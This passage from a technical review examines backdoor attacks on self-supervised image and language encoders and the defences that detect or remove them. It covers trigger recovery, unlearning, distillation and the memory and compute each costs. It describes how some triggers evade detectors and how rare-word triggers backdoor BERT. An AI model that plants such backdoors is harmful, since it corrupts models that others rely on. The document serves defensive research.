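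Several attacks avoid DECREE by not using a fixed patch. They suggest that other kinds of trigger can work on encoders, although Feng and colleagues had concluded that such triggers hardly work after trying two with BadEncoder. Both, including WaNet's slight bending of the image, succeeded only about 10% of the time on a ten-class task. *DSBA* varies its trigger from image to image, and all its triggers score above DECREE's threshold of 0.1. *IPBA* (2025) reports the same for imperceptible triggers in federated learning, where many participants train one encoder without pooling their images. In *HPE* (2026), another federated attack, the server uses DECREE to screen participants' encoders, and the backdoored ones get through. All three results come from the attacks' designers, who knew DECREE's threshold. *DeDe* (2024), which proposes a competing defence, also finds that DECREE fails on CTRL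 and on an attack on CLIP, because DECREE can handle only patch-like triggers.

DECREE can also miss attacks that stay dormant until fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six defences that do not reliably stop its attack.

A DECREE score below 0.1 remains strong evidence of a backdoor, since few clean encoders score that low, but a higher score is weak evidence that an encoder is clean.

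SSL-Cleanse has had fewer independent tests. *GhostEncoder* (2023) reports that SSL-Cleanse cannot directly handle triggers spread over the whole image, and that clean accuracy fell to 24% after the full defence. But *GhostEncoder* describes SSL-Cleanse as a defence against two patch attacks, so it may have tested an early version that lacked the magnitude search. The published version detects CTRL, whose trigger is spread over the whole image.

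Even with better clustering, a search for pixel patterns would miss some triggers. Wang and colleagues point out that colour filters and bending effects change each image differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. Their method, UNICORN, also searches for a transformation of the image, such as a filter, and looks for the mask and pattern in the transformed version. Across eight attacks, the triggers it recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. However, UNICORN needs a small set of correctly labelled clean images, so a defender without labels would first have to adapt it to pseudo-classes.

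Some backdoors have no added pattern to recover. *C2 Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary visual concepts as triggers. The attacker relabels training images that strongly show a chosen concept, such as headlights, and fine-tunes a CLIP encoder and its head on them. Any picture that shows headlights clearly enough can then activate the backdoor without being altered. Hu and colleagues built ten backdoored models, each with a different concept. SSL-Cleanse detected one and DECREE detected none.

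## Removing the trigger by updating every weight of the encoder

A defender who finds a backdoor in a downloaded encoder can discard the encoder, but one who has no substitute and can't train one needs to repair it. Defenders have mainly tried unlearning and distillation, both of which can change every weight using far fewer images than pretraining did. Unlearning requires a trigger that the defender has recovered. Distillation uses clean images instead, in the hope that the backdoor won't be transferred because clean images don't activate it.

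### Unlearning a recovered trigger

SSL-Cleanse's removal step, which Zheng and colleagues call Self-supervised Clustering Unlearning, starts from the detector's clusters and the triggers it recovered for the suspicious ones. The defender now makes two copies of the suspect encoder. One, $f$, stays frozen and serves as a reference. The other, $f'$, will become the repaired encoder. For each image $x$:

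1. The defender makes two altered copies of the image by cropping, recolouring and so on. Half the time, the defender pastes a recovered trigger $t$ onto the image before making the second copy.
2. The frozen encoder $f$ turns the first copy, which never carries a trigger, into a reference representation.
3. The trainable encoder $f'$ turns the second copy into a representation, and training adjusts all its weights to bring the two representations closer together.

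With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two alterations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f(a_1(x)),\, f'(a_2(\hat{x}))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \begin{cases} x \oplus t & \text{half the time} \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $x$ shows a cat and $t$ is a trigger that moves images into the aeroplane cluster. The reference encoder still has the backdoor, but its input is the cat without the trigger, so its output represents a cat. At first, $f'$ represents the triggered cat as an aeroplane, so the loss is high. Training lowers the loss by making the output of $f'$ depend on the cat rather than the trigger. The images without a trigger keep $f'$ close to the original encoder on ordinary inputs, which protects clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the trigger half the time gave the best balance.

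The defender never adds a trigger to images from the trigger's own cluster. An aeroplane image is already in the cluster that the aeroplane trigger would move it to, so there is nothing for $f'$ to correct. Training on this combination could even do harm, because $f'$ could lower the loss by treating the patch as a sign of an aeroplane, which is how SSL-Backdoor and CTRL plant their backdoors.

The table gives results in percent for encoders trained with BYOL. For the second and third rows, Zheng and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 encoder for other tasks. GTSRB contains 43 kinds of traffic sign.

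| Pretraining data and attack | Later task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 83.42 → 82.14 | 48.32 → 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | 77.53 → 75.04 | 36.55 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | GTSRB | 72.01 → 70.98 | 38.28 → 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 83.19 → 82.59 | 60.47 → 1.96 |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 60.57 → 60.24 | 33.21 → 0.14 |
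| ImageNet-100, CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 53.33 → 52.65 | 45.10 → 0.35 |

SimCLR and MoCo-v2 encoders gave similar results. Attack success always ended below 2%, which on CIFAR-10 is about what ordinary classification errors would produce, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. A clean encoder that the detector flags by mistake would probably lose about as much accuracy, but the published results cover only poisoned encoders.

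### When the search misses the trigger

These removal figures can't be averages over all the backdoored encoders in the detection test. In the setting of the table's first row, the detector found 35 of the 50 backdoored encoders. If the other 15 had kept an attack success rate of about 48%, the average over all 50 would be roughly 15%, not 1.14%. For a defender who runs the whole procedure on a poisoned encoder, 15% is the better estimate, but it averages encoders that are nearly clean with encoders that haven't changed at all.

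If the detector misses the trigger, the removal step only trains $f'$ to imitate $f$. If it recovers the wrong trigger, $f'$ learns to ignore a pattern that the attacker doesn't use. This might weaken the real backdoor by luck, but the defender can't tell, because measuring attack success requires the real trigger.

A recovered trigger may also be good enough to detect a backdoor but not to remove it. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning with triggers that DECREE had recovered. BadEncoder's attack success rate fell only from 98% to 78% on average, although DECREE detects that attack almost every time. Han and colleagues blame the quality of the recovered triggers, and also point out that DECREE searches once, on the original encoder, while unlearning keeps changing the encoder.

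However, the test may be flawed, because Han and colleagues write that they reduced the similarity between clean images and the same images with the trigger, whereas unlearning has to increase it. Unless that is a wording error, the test provides little information about DECREE's triggers.

### Distilling on clean images

Distillation does not require finding the trigger. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a 2021 defence for classifiers trained with labels, to pretrained encoders. NAD fine-tunes the suspect model on a few clean images to get a teacher, then trains a student to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

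A layer's output $A$ consists of $C$ channels, each a grid of numbers covering the image. NAD combines them into a single grid, the attention map $Q(A)$, and compares the teacher's map with the student's at each layer $l$:

$$Q(A) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |A_c|^p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{Q(A^l_{\text{teacher}})}{\lVert Q(A^l_{\text{teacher}})\rVert_2} - \frac{Q(A^l_{\text{student}})}{\lVert Q(A^l_{\text{student}})\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 .$$

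With $p = 2$, a location where two channels have the values 3 and −1 scores 10, and a location where both have the value 1 scores 2. Dividing the map by its length removes differences in overall strength. The student therefore has to copy where the teacher responds, but not the value of each channel there.

Han and colleagues used ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500. They compared three students with different starting weights. The first started with the poisoned encoder's weights and the second with random weights. The third also started with random weights, but they trained it on the clean images with a contrastive loss before distillation, which they call a warm-up. The table shows clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent, averaged over three later tasks (GTSRB, STL-10 and SVHN). The SSL-Backdoor attack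 here is stronger than the original because Han and colleagues poisoned more images.

| Encoder | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.9 / 99.2 | 72.8 / 62.0 |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 68.0 / 21.6 | 69.8 / 13.9 |
| Student starting from the poisoned weights | 69.6 / 27.5 | 70.7 / 9.3 |
| Student starting from random weights | 70.2 / 17.5 | 69.5 / 5.9 |
| Student starting from random weights, with warm-up | 68.8 / 15.3 | 70.2 / 8.9 |

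Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the teacher. Against BadEncoder, distilling into the poisoned weights left a higher attack success rate than fine-tuning alone. Starting from random weights helped in both cases.

Han and colleagues recommend the warm-up, but it makes little difference with a fine-tuned teacher. It matters more when the teacher is poor. When they made the teacher by pruning neurons instead, the student reached 33% accuracy on traffic signs without a warm-up and 71% with one.

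The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 80.87% to 27.51%, wrongly compares an average over both attacks with a figure for BadEncoder alone. Measured separately for each attack, with a student that starts from the poisoned weights, success falls from 99% to 27.5% for BadEncoder and from 62% to 9.3% for SSL-Backdoor.

Part of the remaining attack success isn't due to a backdoor. Han and colleagues count triggered images that already belong to the target class, so even a clean classifier would have an attack success rate of about 10% on STL-10. Against BadEncoder, the warm-up student's rate was 12% on STL-10 and 29% on SVHN. They attribute the SVHN result to the neighbouring digits in many of that dataset's images.

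The choice of loss mattered less than the paper suggests. Comparing attention maps worked only slightly better than FitNets, an older loss that compares intermediate features directly. Against BadEncoder, FitNets left an attack success rate of 15.9%, with almost the same clean accuracy as attention maps. A different attention loss, however, cut clean accuracy to 56%.

Repeating the distillation doesn't fully remove the backdoor either. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024), further rounds lowered accuracy from 82% to about 75%, while attack success stayed at around 5%.

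Distillation also worked against two newer attacks, reducing CTRL's success rate from 44% to 10% and DRUPE's from 77% to 11%. BLTO's success rate fell only from 52% to 41%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO survives because it tunes the trigger and the representations together, which mixes the backdoor's features with harmless ones. But if BLTO's changes also fool clean encoders, as *Noisy Alignment* reports, some of that 41% would remain even after a perfect repair.

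### Choosing which layers to copy

MIMIC, the main subject of the 2024 paper that tested DECREE's triggers, is a distillation method. It tries to locate the encoder's harmless knowledge before copying it into a student that starts from random weights. The teacher is the poisoned encoder without fine-tuning, because Han and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few images made teachers lose useful features and still left much of the backdoor in place. MIMIC uses 2,000 clean images, or 4% of CIFAR-10's training set.

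MIMIC decides how strongly to copy each layer by estimating its mutual information with the final representation. Mutual information, $I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. For each layer $l$, a small neural network estimates the mutual information $m_l$ between that layer's output and the final representation on clean images. MIMIC converts these estimates into weights:

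$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \operatorname{mean}(m)}{\operatorname{sd}(m)} .$$

Suppose four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.3$. Their weights are 0.68, 0.84, 1 and 1.48, so the last layer counts about twice as much as the first. With $F$ for the teacher, $F'$ for the student and $D_l$ for the difference between their attention maps at layer $l$, training minimises

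$$\mathcal{L} = d_{\cos}\big(F(x), F'(x)\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(F') + \lambda_2 \sum_l \beta_l\, D_l .$$

The first term is the cosine distance between the two representations. The second is the usual contrastive loss for the student on the clean images, and the third copies the attention maps.

The theory behind the layer weights is weak. Han and colleagues found that the estimates rise from layer to layer on clean images but stay near zero on triggered ones, and they conclude that harmless knowledge lies mostly in the last layer. They support this with a theorem that mutual information with the final representation never falls from one layer to the next. But the theorem follows from the general rule that processing data can't add information, so it also holds for triggered images and can't be used to distinguish harmless features from harmful ones.

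In an encoder without randomness, each layer's output fully determines the final representation $z$, so $H(z \mid F^l(x)) = 0$ and the true mutual information is $H(z)$ at every layer. The rising estimates must therefore reflect how easily the estimating network can recover $z$ from each layer. Giving later layers more weight may still be a good rule, but mutual information doesn't explain why.

Without MIMIC's attention term and layer weights, BadEncoder still succeeded 69% of the time on traffic signs, compared with 1.4% against full MIMIC. The student had started from random weights and trained on clean images, so even together these precautions are not enough to keep a backdoor out. Training a student to copy the teacher's final representations can transfer the backdoor.

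Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using three downstream tasks for each. MIMIC reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8.1% for BadEncoder and from 51% to 9.8% for SSL-Backdoor. With adapted versions of seven other defences, the rate remained between 10.6% and 78%. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about MIMIC and trained the encoder to make the mutual information of clean and triggered images similar. This attack succeeded only 33% of the time, and MIMIC reduced that to 12%.

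Average clean accuracy against BadEncoder rose from 76.3% to 76.8%, but the whole gain came from SVHN, where the student beat the original encoder by about 7 points. On the other tasks, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. MIMIC's effect on clean encoders is unclear. The paper tests it on them, but all three accuracies after MIMIC match those for the poisoned encoders to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

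### Combining unlearning with distillation

*SSLDefender* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) recovers a trigger and unlearns it, using a teacher to limit the loss of clean accuracy. The student starts from the poisoned encoder's weights, and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of that encoder.

Their search for a trigger resembles DECREE's in looking for a pattern that makes the representations of all stamped images alike. Instead of adjusting one pattern, it trains $n$ small networks $G_i$ that turn random noise into triggers. If $s_i$ is the average similarity between images stamped with triggers from $G_i$, the search in effect minimises

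$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\max(0,\ \epsilon_i - s_i) - \eta\, I_i\big].$$

Each network has its own similarity threshold $\epsilon_i$, and the first term drops to zero once $s_i$ reaches it. $I_i$ estimates the mutual information between the noise and the triggers, and it rewards a network for producing varied triggers.

The defender then stamps recovered triggers on clean images and trains the student with two terms:

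$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, W\big(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{triggered}}\big) + \beta\, W\big(S_{\text{clean}}, T_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

$S$ and $T$ are sets of representations from the student and the teacher. The first term performs the unlearning by making the student represent triggered images like clean ones. The second term performs the distillation. $W$ is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two sets of vectors onto random directions, sorts the values along each direction and compares them in order. For example, if the sorted values along one direction are 1, 2, 3 for one set and 2, 3, 5 for the other, they differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the distance along that direction is $\sqrt{(1+1+4)/3} \approx 1.41$.

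This distance compares whole sets of images rather than individual images, so the first term could stay at zero even if triggered trucks swapped places with triggered ships. SSL-Cleanse compares each image with another copy of itself, which seems safer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two terms separately against BadEncoder, on a CIFAR-10 encoder trained with SimCLR.

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
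|---|---|---|
| Neither (no defence) | 81.0% | 98.9% |
| Unlearning only | 73.5% | 0.9% |
| Distillation only | 79.1% | 65.3% |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.6% |

Unlearning removes the backdoor and distillation preserves accuracy. Distillation alone left 65%, close to the 69% that MIMIC left when it copied only final representations. Distillation with attention maps left much less in Han and colleagues' tests, so what the student copies from earlier layers seems to matter.

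SSLDefender also provides the best evidence on how accurate a recovered trigger must be. With the triggers it recovered, it reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 1.9% on a CIFAR-10 encoder trained with BYOL. With three made-up triggers, the rate was still 41%, 51% and 77%, so an arbitrary pattern weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it.

The recovered trigger needn't be an exact copy, though. Zhang and colleagues say they aim for a pattern with the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced attack success from 90% to 0.6% for a frequency trigger and from 92% to 1% for a random-noise trigger. With a trigger from DECREE, BadEncoder still succeeded 35% of the time on an STL-10 encoder. In the same comparison, SSLDefender's reported 6.5-point gain in clean accuracy comes from comparing a SimCLR encoder before the defence with a BYOL encoder after it. The gain for the SimCLR encoder alone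 was 0.4 points.

Attack success ended below 9% across four attacks, three datasets and three training methods. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, but in the worst case it fell from 75% to 64%. On a CLIP image encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor, SSLDefender reduced attack success from nearly 100% to between 0.6% and 2% on three tasks, while accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. This is evidence that the approach isn't limited to encoders trained on tiny images.

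SSLDefender's lead over other defences is less convincing, because Zhang and colleagues probably tuned the competing methods badly. In one of their tests, plain fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 41%, whereas in Han and colleagues' distillation study the average drop was 3 to 8 points. SSLDefender's own teacher is a fine-tuned encoder, and a teacher with 41% accuracy could hardly have preserved the student's 87%.

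### Triggers made of words

Language encoders, which turn text into vectors, can carry similar backdoors. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which adding a rare word, such as "pulchritude", gives almost any text the same representation. In a backdoored version of the encoder BERT, texts containing a trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another and 0.08 with clean texts. In a clean BERT, adding the word barely changed the representations, and the similarity to clean texts was 0.97.

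Patronus searches for several trigger words at once. It adds each candidate word to a set of clean texts and computes a loss much like SimCLR's, except that two texts count as a matching pair if they contain the same candidate or both contain none. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed while changing the candidates. The loss is low when the encoder places texts containing the same candidate close together, and far from the clean texts and those containing other candidates.

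A search can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to replace a word all at once. Patronus therefore uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible replacement. If $e_t$ is the vector that the encoder assigns to the current word and $e_w$ the vector for another word in the vocabulary $V$, the next candidate is

$$\tilde{t} = \arg\min_{w \in V}\ (e_w - e_t)^\top \nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L} .$$

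The product approximates the change in the loss from replacing $t$ with $w$, so the search picks the word expected to lower the loss most. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a search over separate pieces could combine them into nonsense. Patronus avoids this by searching a list of 7,000 whole words, each stored as up to six pieces.

After checking the candidates, Patronus cleans the encoder by adversarial training, which makes the encoder resistant to the recovered words. It can also scan incoming text for them. Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus with 15 language models on nine tasks. It detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors, and attack success fell to the level of clean models.

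A trigger is easier to recover in text in one respect, because the defender may find the exact word and can read it. The word also stays the same when a user fine-tunes the model, even though the representation it produces shifts. But the search can only return words on its list, so it would probably miss a trigger that is a sentence or a writing style.

### What the methods assume

Each method needs some combination of a recovered trigger, clean data and a way to keep the teacher's harmful features out of the repaired encoder.

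| Method | Starting weights | Needs a recovered trigger | Clean data in the main tests | How it keeps the backdoor out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Cleanse | Suspect encoder | Yes, linked to a cluster | Unlabelled images, typically up to 10% of the training set | The frozen encoder never sees an added trigger |
| Distillation with a warm-up | Random | No | 5% of the training images | Fine-tuned teacher and attention maps |
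| MIMIC | Random | No | 4% of the training images | Attention maps, with more weight on some layers |
| SSLDefender | Suspect encoder | Yes, one with a similar effect | 5% of clean images, taken from the test set | Unlearning, guided by a fine-tuned teacher |
| Patronus | Suspect encoder | Yes, as words | A small set of clean texts | Adversarial training on the recovered words |

Clean data is the only requirement all five methods share, though it may not have to be perfectly clean. MIMIC still lowered attack success when a quarter of the defender's images carried the trigger. SSL-Cleanse might also tolerate some images poisoned by SSL-Backdoor, because they show the target class, but training on each one would slightly reward the encoder for linking the trigger to that class.

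The content of the clean images matters more than their number. SSLDefender worked well with as little as 1% of the clean images when they came from the same dataset as the encoder's training images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 images with traffic signs, SSL-Backdoor's success rate after the defense rose from 2% to 18% and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. Replacement images from STL-10, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, did less damage but still left attack success at 15%. This is a serious limitation for the many users who don't know what data their encoder was trained on.

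The required amount might also grow with the encoder's size. MIMIC's 4% is 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, but 4% of DINOv3's pretraining set would be about 68 million. A large encoder may need a much smaller share, but these experiments don't test that.

In distillation methods that fine-tune a teacher, how well the fine-tuning removes the backdoor may also depend on how the encoder was pretrained. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* tested a method that cleans image-text models by fine-tuning them with a mixture of contrastive and self-supervised losses. The method failed on models pretrained with a better objective, on datasets of 3 million and 6 million examples, even after an extensive search for good settings. Most of the image encoders in this section were pretrained with SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL, so fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor less in a masked autoencoder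 or DINOv3.

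## What retraining a whole encoder costs

Retraining a whole encoder takes time and memory, and a defender may have enough of one but not the other. Retraining from scratch takes many passes through a large dataset, so it can run for weeks even if the network fits easily on one graphics processor (GPU). A full-parameter update of an existing encoder may finish in minutes, but the GPU has to hold several numbers for every weight while it runs. Zhang and colleagues consider a user who is short of memory but can let a defence run for a long time.

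### The memory account

Let $P$ be the number of weights in the model and $P_t$ the number that training may change. In 32-bit training each stored number takes 4 bytes, so the memory needed is roughly

$$M = \underbrace{4P}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{4P_t}_{\text{gradients}} + \underbrace{8P_t}_{\text{Adam's moments}} + \underbrace{A}_{\text{activations}} .$$

Adam is a widely used algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. For each trainable weight $w$ with gradient $g$, it keeps two running averages, called moments. One tracks the gradient and the other its square:

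$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} .$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects the averages during the first steps. Activations are the outputs of the network's layers, which the GPU stores to compute the gradients.

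Updating every parameter therefore takes 16 bytes per weight plus activations, while a frozen weight takes 4. The table applies these figures to ResNet-18, which most of the defences use, and to three sizes of DINOv3.

| Encoder | Weights | Gradients | Adam's moments | Full update, before activations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million weights) | 0.04 GB | 0.04 GB | 0.09 GB | 0.18 GB | 0.04 GB |
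| DINOv3, 86 million | 0.34 GB | 0.34 GB | 0.69 GB | 1.4 GB | 0.34 GB |
| DINOv3, 307 million | 1.2 GB | 1.2 GB | 2.5 GB | 4.9 GB | 1.2 GB |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | 28 GB | 28 GB | 56 GB | 112 GB | 28 GB |

Retraining the whole of the largest DINOv3 takes more memory than the 80 GB on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Splitting the work across two H100s would leave 48 GB for activations. Freezing the encoder and training only a head of 2.1 million weights, as in the chest X-ray study, takes 28 GB for the encoder and about 0.03 GB for the head. Memory is therefore a good reason to avoid retraining every weight in the largest encoders, but a poor one for the small encoders on which researchers have tested most of these defences.

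The 16 bytes per weight can change with the method. In DBD's first stage, Huang and colleagues used an older algorithm that keeps one running average instead of two, which lowers the total to 12 bytes. SSL-Cleanse's removal step keeps a frozen copy of the suspect encoder beside the one it repairs, which raises the total to 20 bytes, or 140 GB for the largest DINOv3. Training partly in 16-bit numbers shrinks the activations, but many such set-ups also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the memory per weight hardly changes.

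### Activations can outweigh everything else

Activation memory depends on the number and size of the images in a batch. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the first layer turns each image into 64 grids of 32×32 numbers, which take 0.26 MB. Huang and colleagues trained SimCLR with batches of 512 images, each in two altered copies, so the output of this one layer takes 268 MB, more than the weights, gradients and moments of the whole network together.

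A network with fewer weights can still need more memory. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million weights, fewer than ResNet-18, but it passes each layer's output to many later layers. Huang and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on a single 11 GB GPU, but they moved one competing defence to a 32 GB GPU when they used DenseNet-121, because their implementation of it wasn't memory-efficient.

Defenders can reduce activation memory, at the expense of longer training, by discarding activations and recomputing them when needed, or by processing a large batch in several parts and adding up the gradients. *PhiJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for pretraining image encoders, reached an effective batch of 8,192 images by splitting the batch, with 512 images on each of four GPUs and four rounds per update. Splitting is less straightforward with SimCLR because its loss compares each image with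 the others in the batch, so smaller parts mean fewer comparisons. SSL-Cleanse's removal loss compares an image only with another copy of itself, so a defender with little memory should be able to use small batches.

### Freezing early layers or updating scattered weights

Partial retraining saves different kinds of memory depending on where the trainable weights are. Suppose that layer $l$ multiplies its input $h_{l-1}$ by the weights $W_l$ to get $a_l$, and then applies a non-linear function, $h_l = \sigma(a_l)$. Write $\delta_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_l$. Training works backwards from the last layer using

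$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\, h_{l-1}^\top, \qquad \delta_{l-1} = \big(W_l^\top \delta_l\big)\odot \sigma'(a_{l-1}) .$$

To compute the gradient for a layer's weights, the GPU needs that layer's input, which it must have stored, and $\delta_l$, which it can get only by working back through every later layer.

If the first ten of twelve layers are frozen, the backward pass can stop at layer 11, so the GPU can discard the first ten layers' activations as soon as it has used them. If the layers are equal in size, activation memory falls to about a sixth. The defender also doesn't have to store gradients and optimizer moments for the frozen layers, or spend time on most of the backward pass.

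A defender might instead update only 1% of the weights, spread through all twelve layers. For the largest DINOv3, gradients and moments for 1% of the weights take 0.84 GB instead of 84 GB, so the total before activations falls from 112 GB to about 29 GB. But the GPU still has to propagate $\delta$ back to the lowest layer that contains a trainable weight. It can discard the inputs of layers whose weights are all frozen, but it must keep the values that the non-linear steps need. The savings also depend on the software, since a simple implementation computes the gradient for a whole layer and then discards most of it.

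On ResNet-18, the same 1% update saves only 0.13 GB of memory. A defender who runs out of memory with a small encoder should first try reducing the batch size or freezing the early layers.

### How long the defences take

Huang and colleagues describe DBD's cost relative to ordinary supervised training, not in hours. SimCLR costs about four times as much, training the head on a frozen encoder about 60% as much, and MixMatch about twice as much. These ratios must be for one pass through the data, because ten passes that update only the head could hardly cost 60% of a full training run. On CIFAR-10, DBD makes 100 passes with SimCLR, 10 with the frozen encoder and 190 with MixMatch, while the supervised baseline makes 200. The total is therefore

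$$\frac{100 \times 4 + 10 \times 0.6 + 190 \times 2}{200} \approx 3.9$$

times the cost of supervised training. If the ratios did describe whole stages, the total would be 6.6. With the 1,000 SimCLR passes of Huang and colleagues' first experiment, it would be about 22, so the shorter first stage saves most of the cost.

The fourfold ratio for SimCLR may not apply to other methods. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which adapts large encoders to specialised images, measured 0.74 seconds per self-supervised training step and 0.68 seconds per supervised one, a difference of only 9%. Its method, model and GPUs differed from DBD's, and a self-supervised run may need more steps.

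SSL-Cleanse is much quicker because it starts from the suspect encoder. Zheng and colleagues report that finding the trigger took about 20 minutes with 10% of ImageNet-100, and removing the backdoor, which updates all the encoder's parameters, took about 7 minutes. They used two 24 GB RTX 3090 GPUs. If both worked throughout, the whole defence took about 0.9 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour).

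T-Core, the defence for users who can't train a whole encoder, took longer on CIFAR-10 than SSL-Cleanse's removal step did on its own images. Zhang and colleagues measured each stage with ResNet-18 and batches of 128 images.

| Stage of T-Core | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first trusted images | 294 s | 5,312 MB |
| Adding more trusted images | 60 s | 3,338 MB |
| Filtering the encoder's channels | 106 s | 3,484 MB |
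| Training on a growing set of trusted images | 642 s | 4,794 MB |
| Whole defence | 1,102 s | 5,312 MB |

The paper's text gives peak memory as below 5 GB, but the measured peak is slightly above 5 GB. Memory use peaks during the comparison of images across layers, before any repair of the encoder. This stage's running time grows almost in proportion to the data, from 7 seconds with 100 images per class to 294 seconds with 5,000 per class, or 50,000 in total. SPECTRE took 457 seconds on the same images.

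Zhang and colleagues attribute T-Core's low memory use to updating only some of the parameters. That can't be the main reason for ResNet-18, because the gradients and moments for all its parameters take only 0.13 GB. The filtering stage trains less than 1% of the encoder's weights, which needs under 2 MB for gradients and moments, yet the stage used 3,484 MB. Measuring a full-parameter update on the same machine would show how much memory T-Core saves.

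By comparison, *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 to recognise British wildlife with a peak memory use of 3.8 GB, although even the smallest DINOv2 has more weights than ResNet-18. Each run on the full data took about 44 minutes. The comparison suggests that a defence's memory use on ResNet-18 is a poor guide to what a larger encoder would need. It doesn't show that T-Core is wasteful, because this was ordinary fine-tuning with no defence, and the batch sizes and software differed.

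Zhao and colleagues timed Patronus's search for trigger words in text encoders. Against two related attacks, the thorough version took 31 to 32 hours for each set of 30 models, or about an hour per model. A faster version, which improves one candidate word at a time, took 9 to 10 minutes per model but found only 59% to 94% of the triggers, compared with 77% to 100% for the thorough version. These times don't include cleaning the encoder afterwards.

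### What it costs to pretrain an encoder today

The encoder in *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) is the closest in architecture to those in the defence experiments. It is a ResNet-18, and training it for 1,000 passes took about 12 hours on eight H100s, or about 96 GPU-hours. *PhiJEPA* reports the training compute for ViT-B encoders, which have about 86 million weights. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) compares DINOv2 with several models trained on captioned images. Siméoni and colleagues report the training compute for the largest DINOv3.

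| Encoder | GPU-hours | GPU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 for microscope images | about 96 | H100 | *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* |
| ViT-B, PhiJEPA method | 102 | H100 | *PhiJEPA* |
| ViT-B, I-JEPA method | 225 | H100 | *PhiJEPA* |
| ViT-B, iBOT method | about 530 (estimate) | H100 | *PhiJEPA* |
| DINOv2, largest version | 22,000 | A100 | *DINOv2 Meets Text* |
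| OpenCLIP | 50,800 | A100 | *DINOv2 Meets Text* |
| CLIP | 73,728 | V100 | *DINOv2 Meets Text* |
| MetaCLIP | 92,160 | V100 | *DINOv2 Meets Text* |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 61,440 | H100 | Siméoni and colleagues |

A defender with four H100s could train a ViT-B encoder with PhiJEPA in about 26 hours. An organisation that can use an encoder of that size and has clean pretraining images could realistically retrain from scratch instead of repairing the encoder it has. The same four GPUs would need about 640 days to train the largest DINOv3 model. Filtering methods such as PatchSearch train two encoders, which could nearly double the GPU time.

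GPU-hours in the table aren't directly comparable across the V100, A100 and H100, which are successive generations of GPU. CLIP and MetaCLIP differ by 25% in GPU-hours even though both used the same type of GPU and processed 12.8 billion training samples. PhiJEPA and I-JEPA are the fairest comparison because both ran on the same four GPUs. The iBOT figure is an estimate.

The 68,000-fold difference between DINOv3's 61,440 GPU-hours and SSL-Cleanse's 0.9 doesn't measure how much compute repair saves. DINOv3 has over 600 times as many weights as ResNet-18, its training set is more than 100,000 times as large as the one SSL-Cleanse used, and an H100 is much faster than an RTX 3090. The microscope encoder, which has the same architecture as the one SSL-Cleanse repaired, took about 100 times as many GPU-hours to train, though the images and GPUs were different.

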